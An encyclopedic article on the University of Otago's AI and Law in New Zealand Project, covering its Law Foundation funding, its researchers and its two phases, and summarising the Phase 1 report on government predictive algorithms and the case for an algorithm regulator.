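# The University of Otago's Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project: origins, funding and structure

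## The Law Foundation's grant and why it was made

The Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project (AILNZP) was a study of what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for New Zealand's law and public policy. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Otago, in Dunedin, carried it out with NZ$432,217 from the New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust. Phase 1 ended in May 2019 with a report on government use of predictive algorithms, and Phase 2 in May 2021 with a report on AI and work. A predictive algorithm uses data on past cases to estimate an unknown fact about a new case. For example, if 60% of prisoners released at a certain age with a certain number of convictions reoffended within two years, a simple predictive algorithm would give the next prisoner who fits that description a 60% chance of doing the same.

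### The Law Foundation and Otago before 2016

The Law Foundation dates from 1982 and gave its first grants in 1992. Its capital originally came from money that legislation assigned to it, but this entitlement ended in 2008. After that, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Supporting Independent Legal Thinking*, the trust's only income was investment returns, donations and bequests. The trustees knew that the more research they funded, the harder it became to keep the fund going.

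The New Zealand Law Foundation had long funded work at Otago, including some on AI. Its general grants list includes $40,000 in 1994 and $42,000 in 1996 for the AI laboratory in Otago's Department of Computer Science. The 1994 grant paid a post-doctoral fellow to write programs that would help explain how judges reach decisions, using cases under the Family Protection Act as the test. The Faculty of Law's Human Genome Research Project, which studied how the law should treat human genetic technologies, received about $2.7 million between 2002 and 2005, more than any other project on the list.

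The New Zealand Law Foundation Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies (the Emerging Technologies Centre) grew out of the genome work. The Foundation endowed the director's post under Otago's Leading Thinkers Initiative, which paired private gifts with government money. In October 2010 the University of Otago (2010) named Colin Gavaghan, a medical lawyer then at the University of Glasgow, as the first director. Robotics and AI were part of the Centre's remit from the start, along with biotechnology and nanotechnology.

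Gavaghan came to the subject of prediction through criminal justice. In 2013 the Foundation gave him $17,500 to review a bill that would allow the state to detain some offenders after their sentences had ended. The review also covered the wider problem of predicting who is dangerous, and Gavaghan planned a workshop with lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and psychiatrists. This work was a smaller precursor to the later project, with a twenty-fifth of the funding.

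When the Foundation considered an Otago proposal on AI in 2016, one of the applicants held a post that the Foundation had endowed. That is some reason to ask how independent the choice was. Under the rules of the fund that paid for the project, an outside advisory committee reviewed proposals before the Foundation's board decided on them, which is a partial safeguard.

### A fund for the information age

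The fund was the $2 million Information Law and Policy Project (ILAPP). Amy Adams, then Minister of Justice and Minister for Communications, launched it at Parliament on 23 August 2016, and applications opened the next day. The New Zealand Law Foundation's launch release, *New $2M fund for research on information challenges* (2016), lists some of those the Foundation had consulted, including the law schools, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, Google New Zealand, the telecommunications company Spark, and InternetNZ, which is responsible for the .nz domain. The Foundation also held focus groups and meetings with government departments and private law firms.

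Out of these talks came seven themes:

- the global nature of information, and how to manage it and trade in it
- cyber-security and crime
- social change following technological change
- the ownership and exploitation of data
- "philosophical notions", meaning the effect of technology on the State and on democracy
- the ethics of inference, meaning decisions by algorithm and their consequences for society
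- the exclusionary effect of technology on people and businesses without the means to use it

AI was a small part of this. The term does not appear in the launch release, and the fuller brief for applicants, the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Project Overview and Research Themes*, covered it in one paragraph under social change. The trustees expected AI to have a huge impact in the short term, and wanted to know how it might affect court decisions, the practice of law and society at large. They asked what human intervention would be necessary to avoid the pitfalls of predictive analysis. They also pointed out that a prediction is only as good as the data behind it, so an algorithm could reinforce prejudice already present in the data or in the person entering it.

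The passage on the ethics of inference is longer and much closer to the Otago team's later work. The Foundation wanted research on what happens when the State uses predictions to decide how to treat a citizen, especially to justify coercion. It was not very interested in companies that track people's shopping. Its examples included a court, a social agency, a parole officer, and a future in which a model determines which school a child may attend.

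The Foundation accepted that population models can inform policy and the allocation of resources, but held that false positives (people whom the model wrongly flags) make them an unreliable basis for intervening in one person's life. In the prison example, the 60% figure is useful to an official deciding how many places a rehabilitation course needs. If a parole board relies on the same figure to keep all 100 prisoners inside, it also detains the 40 who would not have offended again, and it cannot identify those 40 from the figure.

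The Foundation's other argument was that better accuracy would not settle the matter, because "good predictive legitimacy does not necessarily justify the exercise of coercive powers". It was more concerned with the relationship between citizen and State: whether people can see how an algorithm reached a prediction about them, and whether they have a chance to correct it, change it or have it removed. It also suggested that a prediction might be acceptable as grounds for offering someone help but not for compelling them.

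Otago's proposal had four headings: responsibility, transparency, employment and "machine morality". The transparency question, which singled out the criminal justice system, fits the ethics of inference almost exactly and became the core of Phase 1. Employment, the subject of Phase 2, has much less basis in the brief, where the Foundation expressed a general interest in social change but did not mention the replacement of workers. Phase 2 therefore seems to owe more to the researchers than to the funder. The team may not have tailored Phase 1 to the fund either, since the Foundation consulted the law schools while drafting the themes and Gavaghan had already worked on dangerousness.

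The trustees also called collaboration across disciplines essential and expected teams to span several institutions. The Otago application's three principal investigators (the researchers who hold a grant and are responsible for the work) came from law, computer science and philosophy, but all worked at the same university.

### The award and its two published figures

The Foundation announced the award in December 2016. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Three new projects funded from the ILAPP Fund* (2016) lists the Otago study with a "provisional award" of $337,217 and a further tranche to come. The other two grants, of $22,250 and $19,250, went to the Wellington barrister James Every-Palmer.

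The fuller announcement followed in January 2017. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017) and a nearly identical release from the University of Otago report a grant of $400,000 over three years. The Foundation counted it as the fourth ILAPP award, after Every-Palmer's two and a study of digital currencies. However, the fund's final list of awards, the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Projects Funded*, lists the grant as $432,217.

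Neither organisation explained the difference in these notices. The final figure is exactly $95,000 more than the provisional one, which looks like the promised tranche. So the $400,000 of January 2017 was probably a round number for a total that the Foundation had not yet fixed. The better figure to use is $432,217, because it is exact and the Foundation repeated it in 2019.

*Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), the University of Otago's release for the Phase 1 report, quotes Lynda Hagen, the Foundation's executive director, as saying that the project had received the "lion's share" of ILAPP's money. If the phrase means most of it, Hagen was exaggerating. The list has 17 entries, and the 16 that give a sum add up to about $1.77 million. The project received about 24% of that, or about 22% of the original $2 million. The total is approximate, because several of the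 sums are maxima and the list omits Every-Palmer's $19,250 grant, but no plausible correction would bring the project's share near half. Hagen was also speaking before the fund had closed, when the share may have been somewhat higher.

What the list does support is that Otago's was the largest award, by a good margin over nearly everything else:

| Award | Sum | Share of itemised total |
|---|---|---|
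| Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand (Otago) | $432,217 | 24% |
| Technology in legal education (led from Waikato) | $347,000 | 20% |
| Two international research fellowships | up to $125,000 each | 7% each |
| Median of the 16 itemised awards | about $80,000 | 5% |

Hagen justified giving so much to one team on the grounds that New Zealanders did not understand AI and its effects well, which made research urgent. The 2017 announcement indirectly supports this, because its examples came from abroad. They included PredPol, which American police forces used to predict where crime would occur, the software that some American courts consulted on reoffending, and an American law firm's "AI lawyer". Hagen later called the Phase 1 report the first significant, independent and multi-disciplinary analysis of how New Zealand's own agencies used algorithms. If that is right, the Foundation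 was paying in 2016 to find out whether the American problems also existed in New Zealand.

The published notices contain no breakdown of the grant by salary, travel or phase, although a budget must have existed because ILAPP required one from every applicant. Under the plan announced in 2017, the project would employ two post-doctoral researchers, review the international literature, consult experts overseas, and study other countries' experience, especially that of the United States. Two research salaries over three years would probably absorb most of a grant this size, but that is an inference.

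### The decision to stop making grants

In March 2019, two months before the Phase 1 report came out, the Foundation announced that it would go into recess. It had given away more than $30 million since 1992 and had about $12 million left. In the New Zealand Law Foundation's *NZ Law Foundation to go into recess* (2019), Hagen described the choice as stopping while some capital remained or spending it all. The trustees chose to stop. They planned to hold a last funding round in mid-2020, let the $12 million grow from investment returns, and start making grants again in 10 to 15 years, around 2029 to 2034.

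The trustees promised to honour every grant on their books at 30 June 2020 and to keep the Foundation running until those projects were complete. The Foundation had approved the Otago team's grant years earlier, so the recess gave no reason to cut Phase 2 short. The Foundation listed that phase as finishing in November 2020. The report came out on 25 May 2021, well into the recess, and the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Publications & Resources* credits ILAPP with the funding.

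ILAPP stopped taking applications on 1 July 2019, five weeks after the university announced the Phase 1 findings, so the team had very little time to turn them into a proposal for a successor grant. The Foundation's general grants programme stayed open for another year, but none of the grants listed for 2020 concerns AI. Both had closed by the time the Phase 2 report appeared.

The Law Foundation pointed researchers towards the Michael and Suzanne Borrin Foundation, a newer funder of legal research. Andrew Butler, the Law Foundation's chair, said that the Borrin Foundation's arrival had made the decision easier. Judge Ian Borrin had left it $38 million, according to LawTalk, the New Zealand Law Society's magazine. But its standing commitment to projects funded jointly with the Law Foundation was at most $150,000 a year, about a third of what the Otago project had received, and this joint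 funding ended when the Law Foundation went into recess. Anyone who wanted to continue the Otago work on the same scale would have had to make a new case to a funder that had not been involved in it.

As of August 2026, the New Zealand Law Foundation was still in recess. It maintains a prize for young lawyers and a scholarship for women in law, and its board occasionally makes small grants. The Emerging Technologies Centre has lasted because its director's post has its own endowment, although the post was vacant for several years after Gavaghan left in 2022. In November 2025, the University of Otago named Mariela de Amstalden, a specialist in law and technology, as the second director, starting in June 2026. The post does not come with a fund like ILAPP, so any new research team will need money from elsewhere.

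## How the work was divided among departments, people and phases

The Otago team announced four lines of research in January 2017, reduced them to two topics on the project's website, and eventually divided the work into two phases, each with its own report. One of the original four lines almost disappeared, and another got only about a page in each report.

### From four headings to two phases

The University of Otago listed the four headings as responsibility and culpability, transparency and scrutiny, employment displacement, and "machine morality". "Machine morality" probably referred to problems like those raised by driverless cars. Mercedes had recently announced that its cars would protect their occupants ahead of pedestrians in an imminent crash. Gavaghan argued that people forgive a human driver's snap decision, but a programmer can choose the rule calmly and in advance, so someone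 has to decide what it should be.

The project's aims page later listed only two topics, prediction in the criminal justice system and AI in employment. The team held separate workshops on each. The University of Otago lists a roundtable on AI in criminal justice, which the team held in Oxford in November 2017 and in Dunedin that December, and another on AI and employment, which it held in the same two cities in November 2018 and September 2019.

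By 2019 the topic had broadened from criminal justice, and *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) defines Phase 1 as a study of predictive models in government departments generally. The original focus is still visible in the report. The chapter on current uses gives criminal justice about ten pages and the government's stocktake of all its algorithms about one, and both appendices concern criminal justice tools.

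The authors do not explain why they widened the topic, but they probably wanted to cover government decisions outside courts and prisons that team members were already discussing publicly. In September 2017 the three principal investigators discussed on Radio New Zealand a risk-prediction system at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer. In April 2018 members of the team called for more transparency in immigration decisions.

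The contents pages of the two reports show what became of each heading:

| Heading in January 2017 | Phase 1 report (2019) | Phase 2 report (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and scrutiny | A section on transparency and a 25-page chapter on regulation | Part of one section |
| Employment displacement | No section | The whole report |
| Responsibility and culpability | One section, "Liability and personhood" | One section, "Responsibility" |
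| "Machine morality" | No section | No section |

The project devoted a full report to employment, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin, 2021), but job displacement is a small part of it. The section on technological redundancy fits on one page. Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin declined to forecast how many jobs would be lost, partly because "we are not economists", and instead examined how AI would change the jobs that remained.

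Nobody published a reason for dropping machine morality. Both reports discuss ethics at length, but neither has a section on what moral rules a machine should follow. One possible reason is that Michael Cameron, a government lawyer and one of the Otago project's listed collaborators, was already studying driverless cars on a New Zealand Law Foundation fellowship. His 192-page report came out in April 2018, but it was about law reform, so it would not have made the moral question redundant. A simpler explanation may be that the team organised the phases around systems that departments and employers were already using.

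### Why government came first

The team started with government AI because New Zealand could do something about it. A state can change its own departments fairly easily, especially a small state with technically literate institutions. Many of the problems with multinationals such as Google and Facebook require international agreements, which take a long time to negotiate. In the Phase 1 report, Gavaghan and colleagues wrote that the multinationals' AI was, if anything, the more important subject, and that it urgently needed regulation.

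They also expected the work on government to help with later work on the companies, because both build predictive models with much the same techniques. These include regression (fitting a line or curve to past cases) and neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights). New Zealand could improve its own government's use of these models and set an example for other countries.

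The argument about speed holds for New Zealand, but not everywhere. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already restricted fully automated decisions, without waiting for a worldwide agreement. California acted alone when it required bots that try to influence votes or purchases to identify themselves. Size presumably explains the difference, since a company can more easily ignore or leave a market of five million people.

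The claim that lessons would carry over from government to companies is more doubtful. The techniques are similar, but much of the law in the Phase 1 report applies only to public bodies. Section 23 of the Official Information Act gives people a right to reasons for official decisions, and an official generally cannot hand a statutory power to another person or to software without Parliament's approval. Neither rule applies to Google. The lessons that carry over are mostly technical, such as how to test a model's accuracy or explain its predictions. The researchers partly conceded this when they wrote that regulation might look quite different in the two settings.

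Phase 2 covered the effects of commercial AI on New Zealand workplaces, again leaving the multinationals aside. The team's theory was that a small country might control these effects sooner than the technology itself. Knott later took up the harder problem through the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. He was lead author of three of its reports between 2021 and 2023, two on the algorithms that choose what social media users see and one on detecting AI-generated content. The work therefore followed the sequence the team had in mind, but outside the project and mainly through one of its members.

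### What law, philosophy and computer science each did

The University of Otago said in 2019 that the project needed all three disciplines so that the rules would fit the technology and reflect the right moral and political values. The reports do not credit chapters to individual authors, so who wrote what is partly guesswork, but each field's contribution is fairly clear.

The project's definition of its subject came from computer science. The technical chapter of the Phase 1 report covers methods from eighteenth-century life insurance tables to neural networks, and treats them all as predictive models. This was useful to the lawyers because a statute about "AI" would invite arguments over which software is advanced enough to count. One that instead covered models trained on past cases would apply to both a neural network and a statistical formula that a department had used for twenty years.

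The lawyers worked out which existing rules applied, from privacy to employment law, and what those rules did not cover. The philosophers asked what the rules were for. Among other things, they considered which of several incompatible definitions of fairness an agency should use in Phase 1, and why work matters to people apart from the pay in Phase 2. In September 2019, Maclaurin gave a seminar contrasting current fears of losing work with Bertrand Russell's view that people do far too much of it.

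The neglected heading, responsibility, is a good example of a question that needed all three. Suppose a self-driving van misreads a junction and wrecks a parked car. If a badly assembled brake caused the crash, the owner of the car can sue the manufacturer. If the fault is in software that learned its behaviour from data, the law is less clear, partly because courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. (New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme should, or could, cover personal injury, so damage to property is the harder case.)

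In 2019 the team considered making developers liable whether or not they were at fault, but warned that developers would pass the cost on to buyers and might innovate less. It also considered making the algorithm a legal person, with an insurance fund to pay its damages. New Zealand had already given legal personhood to the Whanganui River. However, an algorithm would need some form of registration so that a court could tell whether an updated version was still the same "person". Another problem was moral, because a human operator might take the blame for a decision they had no real power to control.

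Much of this depends on whether the software keeps learning once it is in use. By 2021 Gavaghan and colleagues thought that concern about responsibility for self-learning systems was often overstated, because most learning took place in-house, before a product's release or during an update. On that view, the van's developer chose and released the version that crashed, so there is less need to create a new legal person. Their judgement was about the products of 2021 and would need revisiting for systems that learn while in use.

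### The five researchers

Gavaghan led the project. He also directed the Emerging Technologies Centre, taught medical and criminal law, and was deputy chair of the Advisory Committee on Assisted Reproductive Technology. He had been an expert witness in the High Court case on assisted dying brought by Lecretia Seales, who was terminally ill.

Alistair Knott, the computer scientist, had studied philosophy and psychology at Oxford before taking a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. He researched computer models of language and the brain. James Maclaurin, the philosopher, had trained in mathematical information theory and the philosophy of science, and had co-written a book on what biodiversity is. Much of his work was on how academic research becomes public policy. Each man had some background in the other's subject, which probably made the collaboration easier.

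Knott also had a commercial interest in AI. The University of Otago's *Project Personnel* lists him under both the Department of Computer Science and Soul Machines, an Auckland AI company. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Ali Knott*, he worked for the company on contract from 2016 to 2023, which covers the whole project. He worked on putting his model of language into the company's software and on its ethics policy.

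This mattered little in Phase 1, which was about government, but more in Phase 2, which covered chatbots and other systems that talk to customers, because Soul Machines was in a related business. The university disclosed the connection on the personnel page and in the programme for the 2019 employment workshop, but Knott's biography in that year's press release and the acknowledgements in the Phase 2 report do not mention it. There is no obvious sign that the connection softened the report's conclusions. The report said that New Zealand should seriously consider making bots identify themselves, at least where the stakes are high, and a company that sells conversational software would have little reason to lobby for that.

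The 2017 plan included two post-doctoral researchers, but the university gave that title to only one, John Zerilli, in the Department of Philosophy. Zerilli had practised law for three years before taking a doctorate in cognitive science and philosophy, so he covered two of the project's three disciplines. He left in mid-2019 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

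The other researcher was Joy Liddicoat, an assistant research fellow who was a practising lawyer rather than a recent PhD graduate. The University of Otago's staff profile, *Joy Liddicoat*, records that she spent eight years as a Human Rights Commissioner and later managed investigations as an assistant commissioner at the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. She had also been vice president of InternetNZ since 2014, as InternetNZ's *Joy Liddicoat elected Vice President* (2014) reported. The project therefore got the two researchers it had planned, though not two post-docs. This was arguably better, because Liddicoat knew how a regulator handles complaints from working at one. She stayed on the team after Zerilli left.

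### Who wrote what

The Phase 1 report lists all five as authors. The three principal investigators come first, in alphabetical order, so the order does not show who did the most. Zerilli is first author of two philosophy papers written with the three investigators, one on whether people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers (2018) and one on human control of automated decisions (2019). Liddicoat is first author of a 2019 article in the *New Zealand Law Journal* on the public sector's use of algorithms. The investigators seem to have led the reports and the two researchers much of the academic writing.

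The Phase 2 report lists only the three investigators as authors. They thanked Zerilli for advice and comments, understandably, since he had been at Cambridge for nearly two years. Liddicoat's absence from the list is harder to explain. The investigators credited her with "extensive research relating to this project" and with organising the workshops in Oxford and Dunedin. The programme for the Dunedin event, the University of Otago's *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2019), lists her as one of four "project authors". The month before the roundtable, she had given a talk on AI and New Zealand's labour laws. Either her role changed after 2019 or the team used a stricter test of authorship, but the report does not show which.

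The same five people wrote a book for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (Zerilli, Danaher and colleagues, 2021), with John Danaher, a lawyer at the University of Galway whom the project already listed as a collaborator, and Merel Noorman of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Zerilli was the main author. MIT Press published it in February 2021, three months before the Phase 2 report. Reimer (2021), reviewing it for a London School of Economics blog, praised its clear explanations and thought it deserved a wide readership. The book probably reached more readers outside New Zealand than either report did.

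### Dates, and where the five are now

The project's published dates conflict. The January 2017 announcement described a three-year study, which should have ended around the start of 2020. A University of Otago page on the law faculty's research also gives its length as three years, but dates it 2018–2021. The later start cannot be right for the work as a whole, because the team held its criminal justice workshops in November and December 2017. The most defensible span is about four years and four months, from the full announcement in January 2017 to the last report in May 2021. The final workshop took place in September 2019, so most of the overrun was spent writing up the work. The pandemic may explain some of it, and the authors added a section on Covid-19 and jobs.

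Maclaurin is the only one of the five still at Otago. He is a professor of philosophy and director of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP), which the project's leaders set up in 2018. Knott left in 2022 and is now Professor in Artificial Intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, where he directs a research group on AI and society that works closely with CAIPP. Gavaghan is Professor of Digital Futures at Bristol's law school, according to the University of Bristol's *BDFI Academics*. Zerilli has moved back into law, and King's College London's *John Zerilli* lists him as Senior Lecturer in Digital Law.

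Liddicoat's current position is less clear. InternetNZ's members elected her president in July 2021 (Liddicoat, 2021, *Thoughts from our new President*). She has since handed over the role, and her successor thanked her in InternetNZ's *Annual Report 2024–2025* for leaving the organisation "in such a strong position".

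## Phase 1: predictive algorithms in government

Phase 1 ended with a proposal to regulate the government's predictive algorithms. During this phase, two agencies were publicly criticised over their software, and the team took a position before finishing its research.

The work began with the criminal justice roundtables in Oxford and Dunedin in late 2017. In the Phase 1 report, Gavaghan and colleagues thanked 15 people for joining workshops and informal meetings in 2017 and 2018, and relied on research by several of them. Sam Corbett-Davies had shown that common definitions of fairness conflict with one another. William Isaac had co-written a study of how predictive policing can create a feedback loop, in which officers patrol where the software sends them and the crime they record there appears to confirm the prediction.

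### Two disputes and a call for oversight

In September 2017 it emerged that ACC, the accident insurer, used a predictive tool to profile its clients. In April 2018 the Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, suspended a tool that Immigration New Zealand had been developing for 18 months. He had only just learned that it existed. The tool estimated the harm and cost of letting a particular overstayer remain in the country. Immigration New Zealand denied that it relied on ethnic profiling, and the public heard that it was "just an Excel spreadsheet". Knott pointed out that many algorithms can run in Excel, so this description did not identify the algorithm or show how often it was wrong.

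Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli published the team's response, *Where did it algo wrong?*, on 19 April, calling for an agency to oversee predictive tools in publicly funded bodies. The agency would publish a complete list of these tools, with each one's inputs, outputs and method of learning. It would also report how often each tool's predictions are correct, whether it is biased against any social group, whether it can explain its decisions, and how staff learn to use it. Gavaghan complained in Scoop's *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body* (2018) that the public mostly learned about these systems from media "exposés".

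This proposal was milder than the one the team made a year later. The agency would advise departments on buying, building and evaluating their tools, perhaps from inside Statistics New Zealand or the Department of Internal Affairs. The article did not mention a power to refuse permission.

The government responded within two weeks. On 2 May Clare Curran, the Minister for Government Digital Services, announced plans to formalise the government's relationship with the Emerging Technologies Centre, as a first step towards an ethical framework for AI. According to the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018), talks with central government after the April article also led to the founding of CAIPP, which Gavaghan and Maclaurin headed, with Knott as a founding member. CAIPP is the clearest documented effect of the team's call, but it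 was a research centre that the government could consult and had no authority over any department.

CAIPP and the Emerging Technologies Centre then signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Internal Affairs, probably in mid-2018. The University of Otago said the memorandum was for continuing consultation and sharing the project's findings.

In October 2018 the same department and Statistics New Zealand published the *Algorithm Assessment Report*, a stocktake of 32 algorithms in 14 agencies. It came close to the list the team had wanted. The team still criticised it, despite having a formal tie to one of the two agencies. In a response from the University of Otago (2018), Maclaurin welcomed the stocktake but said that a list is very different from an audit. The report contained almost nothing on the algorithms' accuracy, the kinds of error they made, or whether the errors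 fell more heavily on some groups. Knott repeated the four questions from April. Nobody in the response claimed that the team had caused the stocktake.

### Why "predictive models" and not "AI"

The Phase 1 report of May 2019 surveyed predictive algorithms, their uses in New Zealand and abroad, the concerns about them, and the ways a government might control them. The team did not test any algorithms itself.

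The first task was to decide what to regulate. "AI" was too vague a target. Few people would want an AI law to cover pocket calculators, for example, even though most could not explain how one works. Gavaghan and colleagues instead chose predictive models, which learn from past cases.

An advantage of this category is that a regulator can ask how often any model in it is wrong, in which direction, and for whom, and then compare the predictions with what happened. A regulator cannot check a system that ranks patients for surgery in this way, because no later event shows who should have gone first. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore left ranking systems outside the definition, along with timetable planners and payroll rules.

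The researchers discussed a gap in the definition, which excludes the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool, a checkbox form that police had used since 2007 to add up a young person's risk score. The form is not a predictive model because people designed it themselves, without using software to train it on data. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the score to help select young offenders for "boot camps". The form had seemed reasonable for managing cases but looked much worse as a basis for punishment. Critics objected that many of the questions were proxies for ethnicity, and that some concerned the behaviour of the young person's family and friends.

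Gavaghan and colleagues concluded that rules should sometimes depend on how a tool is used and the harm it could do, regardless of the technology. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for their definition, because a register of only predictive models would have left out one of New Zealand's most contentious scoring tools.

### RoC\*RoI

The report's main New Zealand example is RoC\*RoI ("Risk of re-Conviction x Risk of re-Imprisonment"), which psychologists at the Department of Justice developed in the mid-1990s. It multiplies two probabilities. If a man has a 60% chance of reconviction, and a 50% chance of going to prison if reconvicted, the result is 30%.

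The score has appeared in reports to sentencing judges and the Parole Board. It has also helped determine which prisoners are eligible for rehabilitation programmes.

The model uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The report's appendix lists 22 inputs for the reconviction half, most of them in separate versions for men and women. They include:

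- time spent out of prison since the age of 13
- the gap between the two most recent sentences
- the number of sentences, and their number relative to time out of prison
- the seriousness of past offences
- whether the person offended before the age of 13
- whether the most serious current offence is a traffic offence

Nearly all of this is history that a prisoner cannot change. One advantage is that the score is hard to manipulate, since the only way to improve it is to commit fewer offences.

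Ethnicity was originally an input. In 2003 the Department of Corrections found that it could remove the effect of ethnicity without losing accuracy by recalibrating the other variables, because ethnicity correlated so highly with them. This was meant to be reassuring, but it could also mean that those variables already contained much of the same information. Emily Keddell, an Otago researcher quoted in the report, argued that every other variable would over-identify Māori as high risk. If past policing was harsher on Māori, their conviction counts would reflect that, and so would their scores.

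The report gives no accuracy figure for RoC\*RoI. It says only that many users accept an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen prisoner who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the model ranks three in ten of these pairs the wrong way round.

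This omission is surprising, because Gavaghan and colleagues called independent oversight of accuracy "of central importance". They blamed the lack of readily available information, but they also cited a technical account that the tool's developers had published in 1999, so they could perhaps have done more here.

### The argument for a regulator

New Zealanders already had relevant rights in 2019, including freedom from discrimination, access to reasons for official decisions, and control over personal information. Gavaghan and colleagues wanted to strengthen some of these rights but did not think rights alone would be enough.

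They pointed out that a person has to know about an algorithm before challenging it, and then needs time, money and expertise. Even a successful complaint may achieve little. In a 2010 case, the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of data between a debt collector and a credit reporter had breached the Privacy Act. The complainant could not show that the breach had harmed her, which the Act generally requires for a finding of interference with privacy.

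They also argued that people cannot detect some harms from their own cases alone. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white people and 61% of black people reoffended, so the score meant about the same for both groups. But among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 42% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22% of white defendants. A defendant who sees only one score cannot detect this pattern. Someone has to collect the results for thousands of people and then decide which kind of fairness matters more, because a score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

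Gavaghan and colleagues thought that if oversight were left to the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, an agency would have to deal with several bodies, none of which clearly had the technical expertise or spare capacity. They were open to giving the job to an existing organisation if it also got more resources. In response to the objection that it was too early to regulate AI because its risks were unknown, they said this might be true of AI in general, but the risks of government prediction were already fairly clear.

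Under their scheme, an agency that wanted a new algorithm, or a new use for an old one, would first review the proposal itself. Their model was a questionnaire on privacy, human rights and ethics that the Ministry of Social Development had developed. The agency would send the resulting report, with an accuracy rating, to the regulator, which would either let the proposal through or intervene. The regulator would:

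- publish guidelines on good practice
- keep a register of the algorithms that government uses
- report to the public every year, listing each algorithm's inputs and outputs unless this would help people to game it
- monitor effects after an algorithm is in use
- demand further information or impose conditions
- refuse permission, presumably in rare cases

The authors preferred a regulator with these "hard-edged" powers but thought a weaker one would still be useful. The University of Otago announced the report under the headline "Regulator needed", but the recommendation was more tentative. In their conclusions, the authors asked the government to "consider" establishing a regulator and made no detailed proposal for its form.

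David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought that the report understated the risks. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of expert reactions, he argued that inspecting an algorithm and checking it against existing rules cannot show whether it works. He wanted a regulator like a medicines agency, which would require independent studies, monitor outcomes and be able to stop an algorithm's use. Gavaghan and colleagues had considered medicines regulation as a model, so their position was close to his. But Parry identified a real weakness in their scheme, because the regulator would start from a report by the agency that wanted the tool, and the steps they set out did not include a power to withdraw one already in use.

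Parry also wanted the regulator to listen to Māori groups, whose ideas about collective rights he thought were useful to everyone. Gavaghan and colleagues agreed that Māori needed to be heard. They said the stocktake had found little, if any, evidence that agencies had consulted affected Māori, and that their own survey of concerns did not represent Māori views either.

The other two experts were less critical. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, supported robust regulation and hoped the report would lead to better public education about algorithms. Benjamin Liu, a commercial lawyer at the University of Auckland, put more weight on the benefits. He cited police in New Delhi, who had used facial recognition to find 3,000 missing children in four days. Liu favoured making AI comply with current law and adding rules as needed. He did not comment on the regulator.

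### The trouble with a human in the loop

The stocktake had relied heavily on human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". Gavaghan and colleagues warned that this could be a "regulatory placebo", a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them.

The argument draws on the team's 2019 paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. Decades of research on pilots and other operators show that people stop paying attention when a machine is usually right, and may even trust it over their own senses. Experts are about as prone to this as novices.

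The problem is therefore worst for tools that are good but not excellent. If a tool is wrong half the time, the official using it will soon learn to check everything. If it is wrong once in 50 cases, the official may stop checking, and the person whose case it gets wrong receives no real review. If it is far better than any official, checking adds little and may introduce new mistakes.

The paper proposed that tools that clearly outperform people should handle their part of the work alone, while people concentrate on the parts they do better. Gavaghan and colleagues thought that ACC's new claims system, announced in July 2018, came close to this. Its statistical models could accept straightforward claims, which ACC expected to make up about 90% of cases, and refer others to staff, but they could not decline any. If the software wrongly referred a claim, a person would still decide it, though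 probably more slowly.

The authors still wanted people involved where a tool is unreliable or a case needs discretion. For example, the Court of Appeal had noted that an accident that left a released offender tetraplegic would presumably remove the risk of reoffending, whatever the statistical scores. The authors suggested that officials in such cases form their own view before looking at the algorithm's output, but admitted that this needed more testing.

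In an April 2018 article, the team called good training the solution to officials working on "autopilot". A year later, the report described these habits as largely resistant to training. The later view seems better supported, and it makes the control problem harder to solve through staff training.

### A double standard on transparency?

The team's 2018 paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?*, argued that critics sometimes ask more of machines than of people. A judge gives reasons for a decision but cannot describe the mental processes behind it, and may be mistaken about them. An algorithm should therefore have to give the kind of explanation we accept from people, such as which factors counted and how much. One way to do this is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the algorithm and explain its decisions.

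The comparison is limited because a biased algorithm can affect every case in the country, not only those in one biased judge's courtroom. The simpler model may also give a tidy explanation that does not match what the original did. The report set a stricter standard than the paper by calling for government algorithms to be open to public inspection as well as explainable.

### What happened to the proposal

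From July 2020, government agencies signed the voluntary Algorithm Charter, promising to explain in plain English how algorithms inform their decisions and to be clear about the role of humans in them. This met part of the report's demand for openness, but the Charter did not create an outside body that could check an algorithm before use or refuse permission. A review of the Charter's first year found wide support but difficulties in putting it into practice.

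There is little evidence that the project led to the Charter, which came 14 months after the report and covered similar ground. The University of Otago keeps a long list of the team's activities, down to individual radio interviews, but does not include the Charter. It does record that members later advised the government in other ways. Gavaghan joined the Digital Council for Aotearoa in 2020 and chaired a panel advising the police on technology from 2021.

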